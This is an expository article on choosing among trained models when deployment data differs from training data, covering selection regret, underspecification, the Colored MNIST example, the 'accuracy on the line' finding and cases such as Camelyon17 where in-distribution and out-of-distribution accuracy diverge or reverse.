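# Model selection under distribution shift

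## Why held-out training data can pick the wrong model

Model selection means choosing one of several trained models. The usual method is to hold back part of the training data, score every model on it and keep the one with the best score. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is used on. It often occurs, for example when a tumour detector trained on slides from a few hospitals is used at another hospital, or when a classifier of wildlife photographs is used at a new camera location. Researchers call each identifiable source of data, such as one hospital or one camera, a domain.

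Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with real shifts of this kind. They trained models by empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard method, which minimizes the average loss on the pooled training data. On every dataset, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, meaning accuracy on data from a different distribution, was well below in-distribution (ID) accuracy, meaning accuracy on fresh data from the training distribution. They chose the ten datasets partly because accuracy fell on them, and they describe other real shifts that did not appreciably reduce accuracy, so their results don't measure how often shift lowers accuracy. A fall in accuracy becomes a selection problem only when it is larger for some candidate models than for others.

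### The choice and its cost

The candidates may differ in architecture, in hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which training itself does not adjust), in random seed, or only in checkpoint, the point in training at which someone saved the weights. A selection rule gives each candidate a score and keeps the highest. Write ID(f) for the in-distribution accuracy of a model f, and OOD(f) for its accuracy on the target, the distribution on which the chosen model will work. The cost of a choice is its selection regret:

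regret = OOD(best candidate) − OOD(chosen candidate)

"Best" here means best on the target. A regret of zero means only that no model in the pool beats the chosen one; all of them may still be poor. Computing regret requires labelled target data, which researchers have after the fact but practitioners usually lack. Using those labels to choose the model is called oracle selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who introduced the DomainBed test suite in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, accept oracle results only with a disclaimer and a limit on access to the target. They also argue that selection is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the model, and that it needs its own assumption about how the target relates to the training data.

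In-domain validation picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out training-domain data. It makes the simplest such assumption, that the target has the same distribution as the training data. When that holds, the rule works because each held-out example is an independent draw, so the share a model gets right settles near ID(f) as the sample grows. Adding candidates makes a lucky score more likely, but the effect grows slowly. By Hoeffding's inequality, with n held-out examples and K candidates fixed in advance, all K measured accuracies lie within √(ln(2K/δ) / 2n) of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 2 points, so with at least 95% probability the selected model trails the best in the pool by no more than about 4 points.

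When candidate models barely differ, choosing one by validation score can do little good or harm. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base, a pretrained language model, on a small paraphrase-detection task. Most of the visible difference between runs was sampling noise, and the 15% of runs with the best validation scores did only 0.09% better than average on the test set.

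Under distribution shift the held-out sample still estimates ID(f) just as well. The step that fails comes afterwards, when the selector reads a ranking by ID accuracy as a ranking by OOD accuracy. Call ID(f) − OOD(f) the model's drop. Rearranging the definition of regret gives

regret = [drop(chosen) − drop(best)] − [ID(chosen) − ID(best)]

If every candidate drops by the same amount, the first bracket is zero and the validation winner is still the right choice, however large the drop. Regret appears when the winner's extra drop exceeds its lead on validation data. Collecting more held-out training data cannot help, because it only adds precision to an already good estimate of performance on the training distribution. In many pools, drops are regular across models, an empirical finding known as accuracy on the line.

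Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite a classical result that bounds a model's target error by its error on the training domain plus a measure of divergence between the two distributions. The divergence term is the same for all models of a class, so the model with the smallest bound is the one with the smallest training-domain error, and selecting by the bound amounts to in-domain validation. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) seeks a bound of the same general form for the realistic case in which the same input can have different labels.

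### Kinds of shift

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y changes. In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same, as when a clinic sees older patients but a given scan still indicates the same diagnosis. In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change while p(x | y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common without changing its appearance. In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input calls for a different label. In subpopulation shift, the groups stay the same but their proportions change. This matters most when a model is more accurate for some groups than others. On one satellite-image task, Koh and colleagues measured 55.3% accuracy for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa, so average accuracy depends heavily on the mix of regions,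 and they score such models by their accuracy on the worst group.

Concept shift is the hardest of these. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that the training data does not constrain how the relation between inputs and labels may change, so no method can withstand arbitrary changes. The same limit applies to model selection. When two models disagree, each is the better choice for some possible target, so every selection method has to rule out some targets.

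### Shape and colour: a worked example

Concept shift often arises from a spurious feature, one whose relation to the label holds in the training data but can change elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates this with photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. A network can score well on them by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald et al., 2021) formally defines a feature as spurious if the label still depends on the domain after accounting for the feature's value. In the paper's hospital example, the marks that technicians put on X-rays are spurious because each hospital has its own marking habits, while signs of lung infection are not.

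Arjovsky and colleagues also built a small dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the size of the effect is known exactly. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in grey, and processed each image as follows:

1. Give the image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, so the shape of the digit predicts it 75% of the time.
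3. Choose a colour code by copying the final label and flipping the copy with a probability that depends on the domain: 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training domains, 0.9 in the target.
4. Paint the digit red for code 1 and green for code 0.

Suppose the pool contains two idealized candidates, one that uses only shape and one that uses only colour. The construction determines their accuracies and the share of images on which they disagree.

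| | Training domain A | Training domain B | Both, pooled equally | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour model, accuracy | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape model, accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Images on which they disagree | 30% | 35% | 32.5% | 70% |

In-domain validation selects the colour model, which scores 85% against the shape model's 75%. On the target, the colour model scores 10% and the shape model still scores 75%, so the regret is 65 points. Arjovsky and colleagues found much the same pattern in real networks. A network trained with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) scored 87.4% on the training domains and 17.1% on the target. A network that saw only grey images, and so had to use shape, scored 73.5% and 73.0%. Choosing between these two by in-domain validation would give a regret of about 56 points.

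Better training would not have prevented this. When shape and colour indicate different labels in the pooled training data, colour is right about 65% of the time, so the most accurate predictor with access to both features follows colour on every image. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call cases like this structural failures, in which the best model for the training distribution is necessarily a bad one for the target. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous.

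The example is deliberately harsh, because colour's correlation with the label reverses in the target instead of disappearing. If colour were noise in the target, the colour model would score 50% and the regret would be 25 points. If colour agreed with the label more than 75% of the time, as it does in both training domains, the colour model would be the right choice. Choosing between the models requires some reason to expect one kind of target over another, which depends on the information available.

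Without a record of which domain each labelled training image came from, one can only compare the colour model's overall accuracy of 85% with the shape model's 75%. If the domains are recorded, one can also see that the colour model's accuracy varies between 90% and 80% across domains, while the shape model's stays at 75%. That variation is a warning, but the colour model is still more accurate in every training domain. This setting, with labelled data from several domains and none from the target, is called domain generalization.

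With unlabelled target images, which turn the setting into domain adaptation, we would see the disagreement between the two models rise from 32.5% to 70%, but we could not tell which model had become less accurate. A few target labels would be enough to tell here. With ten, the chance that the colour model does as well as the shape model is below one in a thousand. Real candidates rarely differ this much in accuracy. If two models differ by 2 points and disagree on a fifth of the inputs, it takes roughly two thousand labels to separate them with any confidence.

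### When validation scores tie

In-domain validation fails differently if the labels in the example flip with probability 0.15 instead of 0.25. Shape then predicts the label 85% of the time, exactly as well as colour does in the pooled training data, so in-domain validation gives no basis for choosing between the two models. The tie-break determines whether accuracy on the target is 85% or 10%, and choosing at random gives an expected regret of 37.5 points.

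D'Amour and colleagues gave this situation its current name, underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many models with equivalent held-out performance on the training distribution, even with the architecture and data fixed. If those models behave differently elsewhere, which one the pipeline returns is arbitrary. A good model may well be among them, but the validation score cannot distinguish it from the others. One of their examples is a simple epidemic model in which early case counts determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus one over the duration of infection. Many pairs of transmission rate and duration give the same growth rate and fit the early data identically, yet they predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

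In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset in which the task is to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI data. The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on pairs of this type ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

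Someone choosing among these 100 models by MNLI score would be comparing candidates about a point apart, even though their accuracy on that construction differed by as much as 66 points. However, results were fairly consistent in five of the six main HANS categories. And since guessing scores 50%, even the best run had learned only a little about who visited whom, so perfect selection would not have found a very good model. The differences between runs do seem to be more than noise. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the runs that relied on word overlap and those that used syntax in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are low-error regions in the space of possible weights.

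D'Amour and colleagues showed that the pattern was general. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in random seed. On ImageNet, the usual benchmark, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about twenty times larger. Accuracy on ImageNet had no detectable correlation with accuracy on the pixelated images, so choosing the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy was like choosing one at random. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best of 50 models on the pixelated images is a little over two standard deviations above the average, so a model chosen at random would be about 5 points less accurate than the best, on average.

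Ten retinal-scan classifiers from one pipeline likewise varied more in performance on a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. The effect does not depend on deep networks, since it also appears in linear models. In genomics, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear risk scores that used interchangeable genetic markers, and performance on British patients was only weakly correlated with performance on the "non-British" test group (rank correlation 0.135).

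Training can favour the spurious feature, so different random seeds need not produce equal numbers of models that rely on each feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied tasks in which the stable feature predicts the label perfectly, so using other features cannot improve accuracy. In a digit task with an added two-valued "background colour", they gradually strengthened the link between colour and label in the training data and reversed it in the test data. Their linear classifier's test accuracy fell as the training link grew stronger. They trace the reliance on colour to geometric and statistical imbalances that the correlation creates in the training set. Rerunning one pipeline may therefore produce many models that rely on colour and few that rely on shape.

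The problem persists with larger models and newer tasks. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition system built on a 2-billion-parameter language model, using 460 hours of recorded English and six seeds. Word error rates varied across seeds by 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the same source, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different speech collection. The seed with the best in-domain score did worst on Common Voice. That would happen by chance one time in six, so it is not evidence that better in-domain scores predict worse results elsewhere, but it shows how much worse a model chosen by in-domain score can be on other data. With a version four times larger and three seeds, the spreads were 0.06 and 2.66 points. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech weakened the seed's effect on error gaps between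 demographic groups but did not remove it.

Seed variation also undermines comparisons between architectures or training methods, because someone who trains each option only once is partly comparing seeds. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) simulated such comparisons for medical imaging in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*. They used a seed-to-seed standard deviation of 1 point, a typical value in earlier reproducibility studies. A measured advantage of about 1 point was unreliable at any test-set size, and a safe claim of superiority required an advantage of more than 3 points. Their seed estimates come from datasets of a few hundred cases, and they expect overall variation to shrink with more data, though it may remain substantial within subgroups.

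## When better in-distribution models are also better out of distribution

The BERT and ImageNet models described above had nearly equal validation scores, but most pools of candidates vary much more, and in-domain validation has a good record of ranking models across a wide range of accuracies. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues re-scored existing models on new images gathered by following ImageNet's original collection procedure. On one version of the new test set, the leading models lost a point or less of top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true label is among the model's five guesses. None of the top 13 models on the original images moved more than one place in the ranking. The original winner came second, so selecting it would have meant a regret of 0.1 points. On another version, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but new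 accuracy was still close to a linear function of original accuracy.

### The scatter plot and the probit scale

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, set out to learn how widely this regularity holds. Their method has three steps:

1. Train many models on one distribution, varying the architecture, hyperparameters, random seed and amount of data.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on an ID test set and on an OOD test set.
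3. Plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis.

Both axes show the probit of accuracy, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Percentages stop at 100, so a straight line in raw accuracy can hold only over a limited range, whereas probits have no upper or lower limit. The scale also stretches the region near 100%, where a gain of one point can halve the number of errors. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, compare the two scales on 66 ImageNet models. A line through the raw accuracies is off by 4.4 points for one model, while a line through the probits is within about 1 point for all of them.

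Take an invented line with slope 0.9 and intercept −0.5:

Φ⁻¹(OOD) = 0.9 × Φ⁻¹(ID) − 0.5

| ID accuracy | Probit of ID | Probit of OOD | OOD accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.26 | 60% | 20 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.65 | 74% | 16 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.98 | 84% | 11 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.59 | 94% | 5 |

Every model loses accuracy, and the losses differ a great deal, but the order of the models stays the same. In the equation, Φ and its inverse are both increasing functions, so whenever the slope is positive, a model with higher ID accuracy also has higher OOD accuracy. If all candidates lie exactly on one rising line, in-domain validation has zero regret. The selector doesn't need to know the slope or intercept, and so needs no data from the target. Predicting the chosen model's OOD accuracy does require the slope and intercept, which some methods estimate from agreement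 between models on unlabelled data.

### How closely real models follow a line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and, counting intermediate checkpoints, ran about 100,000 evaluations. The models included convolutional networks, nearest neighbours, random forests and logistic regression on raw pixels. Many of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Others used FMoW, where the task is to identify the type of land or building in a satellite image, and iWildCam, where the task is to identify the species in a photograph from an automatic wildlife camera. The table gives R², the share of the variation in probit OOD performance that the fitted line accounts for.

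| Training data | What differs in the target | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images, same procedure (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images from another source (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | New images, same procedure (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects (estimating an object's position and orientation) | Background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
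| FMoW | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Measurement error may explain part of the looser fit on iWildCam. Its score, macro F1, gives every species equal weight, and many species have ten or fewer test images.

Miller and colleagues varied the hyperparameters of three model families, evaluated a network after each of its 350 passes through the training data, and retrained on subsets as small as 2% of CIFAR-10. In each case, the changes moved models along the original line, with R² of about 0.99. For shifts like these, someone tuning a learning rate or deciding when to stop training can follow validation accuracy and expect target accuracy to rise with it.

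A model can move off the line without becoming a better candidate. Miller and colleagues describe a model that answers at random on some fraction of inputs. Suppose a ten-class model with 95% ID and 84% OOD accuracy guesses on half of its inputs. Its accuracy falls to 52.5% ID and 47% OOD. This is 14 points above the 33% OOD that the hypothetical line would give at 52.5% ID, but the model is far worse than the original. Apart from such mixtures, Miller and colleagues knew of no models trained only on ID data that departed substantially from the line on shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, an earlier re-collection of the dataset.

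A high R² across a wide range of models is weaker evidence about which of two similar models is better. Suppose a pool of models follows the invented line, with ID accuracies spread evenly on the probit scale from 40% to 95%. A model near 84% OOD accuracy would typically fall about 0.7 points from the line if R² is 0.997, and 4 to 5 points from it if R² is 0.881. If these deviations are independent and roughly normal, a model with 95% ID accuracy would beat one with 94.5% on the target about 86% of the time at the higher R², but only about 57% of the time at the lower. Accuracy on the line can therefore be consistent with the seed experiments of D'Amour and colleagues, because their networks' ImageNet scores were too close together for even a strong overall trend to separate them. In-domain validation is thus better for rejecting weak candidates than for ranking the strongest ones.

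### Camelyon17, where the line fails

Miller and colleagues found no such line on Camelyon17, a dataset of small patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. The task is to predict whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. The training set has 302,436 patches from 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals. The ID test set has 33,560 other patches from the same 30 slides. The OOD test set has 85,054 patches from ten slides at another hospital, where staining and imaging differ. Half the patches in each set contain tumour, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

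Models with about 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy on the new hospital. Choosing among them by validation score could have produced a detector no better than chance when one with about 95% accuracy was available, a regret of about 45 points. The R² was 0.40.

Miller and colleagues tested several explanations for the scatter. Averaging each model over ten training runs left R² at 0.39, so chance differences between runs do not explain it. Using ID validation accuracy to decide when to stop each run, and then averaging, raised R² to 0.77, which suggests that much of the divergence arises late in training. Pretraining on ImageNet did not help (R² of 0.05). Randomly altering the colours of the training images, to imitate differences between hospitals' stains, raised average OOD accuracy and brought R² to 0.77, or 0.95 after averaging over runs. Individual runs still differed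 widely. Every model trained this way also had fairly high ID accuracy, so the tight fit may not extend to weaker models.

The number of slides may matter too. Patches from one slide resemble each other, so 85,054 patches from ten slides carry much less information than 85,054 unrelated images. To test this, Miller and colleagues built CIFAR-10 test sets of 10,000 images from many altered copies of a few originals. The fit was very poor with only one or two originals per class and much better with hundreds. Building the training set the same way weakened the fit far less.

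Similar images in the training and ID test sets can also make the ID score unreliable. In an early version of iWildCam, photographs from a single burst could appear in both sets. Pretrained models had similarly high ID scores, but their OOD scores varied widely. When Miller and colleagues used a later version, which splits the photographs by date, the trend between ID and OOD scores was much clearer. Anyone relying on in-domain validation should therefore keep whole bursts, slides or patients on one side of the split.

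### Why a line might appear

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier paper by Recht's group, treats the test sets as mixtures of easy and hard images in different proportions. Suppose every model's error rate is three times as high on hard images as on easy ones, and the share of hard images rises from 20% to 40%. A model with error rate e on easy images then has a total error rate of 1.4e before the shift and 1.8e after it. Every model's error rate grows by the same 29%, so the ranking cannot change.

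**A Gaussian model.** Miller and colleagues prove a linear trend for a simplified problem. The label y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the input x is a point in d dimensions, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μy and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weight vector θ predicts the sign of θ·x. Its probit accuracy is the signal it picks up divided by the noise:

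Φ⁻¹(ID) = θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)

The shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and replaces σ with γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The first term is a line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier, and the second is the deviation from that line. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so θ·Δ/‖θ‖ is typically about 1/√d. In the paper's simulation, with 100,000 dimensions, the deviation is typically about 0.05 on the probit scale, or at most 2 percentage points of accuracy.

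The proof assumes that the shift Δ is independent of the models' learned parameters θ. The shift can be large, but its direction must be unrelated to θ. An adversary who knows θ can break the trend by choosing a Δ that points against θ. Pretraining data can also break the trend, more usefully, by carrying information about the shift into θ.

The linear trend also depends on the shape of the noise. If the original inputs vary more in some directions than in others, adding equal noise in every direction hurts some classifiers more than others, and the trend disappears. If the noise has the same covariance as the data, the trend remains. When Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10, R² was 0.44 with equal noise in all directions and 0.93 with noise that matched the covariance of the images. The theory covers only linear classifiers on idealized data, but here it correctly predicted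 which of two similar-looking shifts would produce the stronger linear trend.

**Similar mistakes.** Mania and Sra start from the observation that image classifiers tend to fail on the same images, and they make no assumption about the shape of the data. For any two models, they define the dominance probability as how often the less accurate one is right where the more accurate one is wrong. Among the 66 ImageNet models, it was always below 9%, and it was below 5% for 76% of pairs.

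If each model is right on every image that a less accurate model gets right, the models form a nested order. With three models at 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy, all three are right on 60% of images, the better two on another 10%, and only the best on a further 10%. The gaps between the models then depend only on how common the last two groups are. If the shift changes the frequency of both groups by similar factors, the three points stay close to a line. Mania and Sra prove a bound on the distance from the line that grows with the size of these changes. They estimate that between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the frequency of each relevant pattern of right and wrong answers changed by a factor between 0.69 and 1.38, give or take less than a percentage point.

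They also show that neither condition is enough alone:

- Three nested models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% can score 50%, 90% and 90% on a target where the frequencies change freely. These points are far from a line, though choosing the best ID model still costs nothing.
- If the same three models make independent mistakes, a shift as small as the one to ImageNet-V2 can give 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%. The weakest model overtakes the middle one by 7 points.

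For model selection, nesting therefore matters more than linearity. Regret equals the share of target images that only the best candidate gets right, minus the share that only the chosen candidate gets right. If two models have a dominance probability of 5% and the shift is within Mania and Sra's ImageNet-V2 limits, the regret from choosing the one with higher ID accuracy is at most about 6 points, and it is zero once that model leads by 9 points or more on ID data.

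The shape and colour models break both conditions. On the pooled training domains, the shape model is right and the colour model wrong on 11.25% of images, a higher dominance probability than that of any ImageNet pair. On the target, this share rises sixfold to 67.5%. The colour model is right and the shape model wrong on only 2.5%, which gives the regret of 65 points found earlier. In terms of the Gaussian model, the shift points directly against the feature the colour model uses. On a scatter plot, the line through the two models would slope downward, an inverse correlation. But if every candidate used shape and differed only in how well it read the digits, each would be as accurate on the target as on the training domains, and in-domain validation would pick the best.

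A practitioner can measure dominance probabilities on ordinary held-out data, but checking how the frequencies change requires labels from the target or a comparable shift. Miller and colleagues observe that lines often appear across a family of shifts, such as several re-collections of CIFAR-10. They therefore consider it reasonable to expect a line on shifts similar to one where a line has already been seen. A hospital group with labelled data from one earlier expansion could plot its candidates on that data before relying on validation scores for the next expansion. Mania and Sra leave open whether models make such similar mistakes because of their data, their architecture or something else.

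### Pretrained models and mixed pools

Many practitioners take a model pretrained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it, which means training it further on data for their own task. Miller and colleagues found that this raised both ID and OOD performance on every task in their comparison. On CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, the fine-tuned models lay on the same line as models trained from scratch, but higher up. On iWildCam, they lay on a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on ImageNet's varied photographs makes a model better at handling unfamiliar camera angles, which helps with new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

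Models that had never trained on CIFAR-10 data lay above the CIFAR-10 line. Miller and colleagues took ImageNet classifiers and, without fine-tuning, restricted their answers to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Their accuracy on the old and new images was closer to equal than that of models on the line. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned web images, was also slightly above the line. Mania and Sra report that CLIP was the only model with improved robustness on ImageNet-V2, and they guess that its mistakes differ from those of earlier models.

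In-domain validation can pick the wrong model from a pool that mixes models from two lines, even if both lines slope upward. Suppose models trained from scratch follow the invented line above, while pretrained models follow one with the same slope but an intercept of −0.2. A scratch model with 92% ID accuracy would score 78% on the target, and a pretrained model with 90% would score 83%. In-domain validation would pick the scratch model, with a regret of 5 points. The scratch model would need about 94.7% ID accuracy to match the pretrained model on the target. It is safer to use validation accuracy to pick the best model within each group, then compare the two winners on data from some other shift.

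However, a separate line does not always cause regret. On iWildCam, fine-tuned models that used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, tended to lie above the line of those that did not. But the best models on both ID and OOD data used no weight decay, so choosing by ID score would still have found a top performer.

### Choosing among pretrained models

Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) ran the most extensive test of in-domain validation on pretrained models in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*. They fine-tuned 100 pretrained image models on tasks from DomainBed and on Camelyon17, using more than 120,000 GPU hours. For each task, they held out one domain as the target and chose learning rates and weight decay by validation accuracy on the others. Across all their DomainBed runs, ID and OOD accuracy were highly correlated once ID accuracy was high enough. They concluded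 that in-domain validation could select near-optimal models in that range.

They also report averages over three seeds for seven of the architectures, all trained with the same settings. Regret can be calculated directly from these averages.

| Dataset and target | Best on validation data | Its validation accuracy | Its target accuracy | Worst target accuracy among the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
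| PACS, art | ConvNeXt-base | 97.76% | 93.51% | 82.83% |
| OfficeHome, art | ConvNeXt-base | 92.43% | 77.20% | 60.49% |
| DomainNet, clip art | ConvNeXt-base | 63.98% | 69.49% | 56.96% |
| VLCS, VOC2007 photographs | ConvNeXt-small | 87.45% | 79.61% | 72.72% |

In all four cases, the model with the best validation score also scored highest of the seven on the target, so the regret was zero. A poor choice would have scored 7 to 17 points lower. On DomainNet, every model did better on the target than on the validation data, because an unfamiliar domain can also be easier.

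The order was less reliable lower in the rankings. On PACS, ResNet-50 beat the vision transformer ViT-base by 0.8 points on validation data but trailed it by 4.2 points on the target. If those two had been the only candidates, selecting by in-domain validation would have led to the wrong choice. The zero regrets in the table depend on having a candidate that is clearly better than the rest on both kinds of data.

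The choice of pretrained model had a large effect. On OfficeHome, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 62.7% on the target, and the best of the specialized training algorithms that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested raised this to 64.7%. A large vision transformer with ordinary training reached 87.4%. Larger models and models pretrained on larger datasets generally scored higher.

Accuracy on the pretraining dataset predicted OOD accuracy less reliably than accuracy on the task itself did. ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with OOD accuracy after fine-tuning, but the EfficientNet family, which was designed through an automated search for high validation accuracy, fell below the trend. Some newer ResNet training recipes raised ImageNet accuracy and often lowered OOD accuracy after fine-tuning. A published ImageNet score can help narrow the choice, but practitioners should still fine-tune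 the candidates and compare them on held-out data from the task.

On Camelyon17, all of Naganuma and colleagues' models exceeded 90% on the held-out hospital, whereas Miller and colleagues had found wide scatter. The two results are not directly comparable, because Naganuma and colleagues reported only models tuned on validation data and held out the first of the five hospitals. Still, the results suggest that careful tuning may avoid some of the worst outcomes.

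### Later evidence

Later studies mostly support in-domain validation as a default, though it loses some performance relative to the best available choice. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews several alternatives to ImageNet on which accuracy fell sharply while rankings stayed stable. On one of them, ImageNot, six well-known learning algorithms trained afresh showed gains similar to those on ImageNet. This supports carrying over the choice of algorithm, rather than the choice of a trained model. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats a link between ID and OOD performance as so likely that it controls for ID performance before comparing results on different OOD datasets.

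*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested models on unfamiliar combinations of familiar attributes. ID validation usually selected better checkpoints than validation on one held-out combination, but its average gap to oracle selection was 9.26%. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) examined six hyperparameter searches for models that outline structures in medical images. In five, the setting with the best validation score was beaten on at least one OOD test set. The searches did not establish that choosing by validation measurably reduced performance, so the differences between the top settings may have been small.

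The trend may not hold for worst-group accuracy. Miller and colleagues found a close linear trend on FMoW even when they scored each model on its worst region. But *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied provenance shift, in which the relation between a record's source and its label changes, and found no strong correlation between ID and OOD worst-group accuracy across five random seeds. Seeds usually produce a narrow range of ID scores, so a trend could still exist across more varied models, but the ID worst-group score gave little help in choosing among those runs.

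Researchers also dispute how representative the benchmarks are. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* argues that a positive correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy can result from pooling different kinds of OOD examples, and *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular benchmarks lack harmful shifts in spurious features. If these papers are right, much of the evidence for in-domain validation comes from targets on which a model like the colour classifier would have lost little accuracy.

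## When the correlation disappears or reverses

On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that validation accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy at a new hospital. Selecting a model by in-domain validation is worse than choosing at random if the models that score highest on validation data score lowest on the target. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in several datasets.

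### Five patterns

Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet models on many datasets and plotted ID against OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues later sorted those plots into four typical patterns and added a fifth, in which OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. This pattern is possible in theory, but Wenzel and colleagues had not observed it.

| Pattern | Example (training data → target) | Consequence for selection |
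|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Clip art → sketches (DomainNet) | The best validation score picks a good model |
| Vertical line | Sketches → photographs (PACS) | Validation scores nearly tie, so the choice needs other information |
| Horizontal line, low on the plot | Infographics → quick drawings (DomainNet) | Every candidate is poor, so choosing well gains little |
| No clear trend | One wildlife camera → another (Terra Incognita) | Validation scores vary but are a weak guide |
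| Falling line | Several hospitals → another (Camelyon17) | The best validation score picks a bad model |

The digit example can produce two of these patterns. The shape and colour models lie on a falling line when the labels flip with probability 0.25, and on a vertical line when the probability is 0.15. Teney and colleagues attribute the vertical and scattered patterns to underspecification, and the falling line to misspecification. Misspecification closely matches the structural failures that D'Amour and colleagues describe, in which ERM favours the wrong model for the target.

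They also order the patterns by the size of the shift, from rising lines under mild shifts to low horizontal lines under severe ones. They describe this ordering as informal, and size is not the only factor, since the direction of the shift also matters in Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model.

Validation scores show only where the models fall on the horizontal axis of the scatter plot. If the points form a vertical line, the scores bunch together, but a rising line and a falling line can produce identical scores.

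### Camelyon17 with deliberately varied models

Teney and colleagues wanted candidates that differed in more than architecture, so they built a large pool from a few networks:

1. They took ten DenseNet-121 image networks that the creators of the WILDS datasets had already trained with different random seeds, and froze everything except the last layer.
2. They retrained that layer from scratch with ERM, using ten seeds per network and from 1 to 10 passes through the data. This gave 1,000 models.
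3. They repeated the retraining with 24 copies of the last layer at once, adding a penalty that pushed the copies apart. This gave another 24,000 models.

The penalty works on gradients. For each training image, the gradient of a copy's top score shows which features would change that score fastest. If two copies rely on the same features, their gradients point the same way and have a large dot product. The training loss adds up these dot products over all pairs of copies:

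loss = classification loss + λ × Σ (gradient of copy i · gradient of copy j)

The researchers set λ to 10 because the copies then spread over a wide range of ID accuracies. The same kind of training can produce models for an ensemble.

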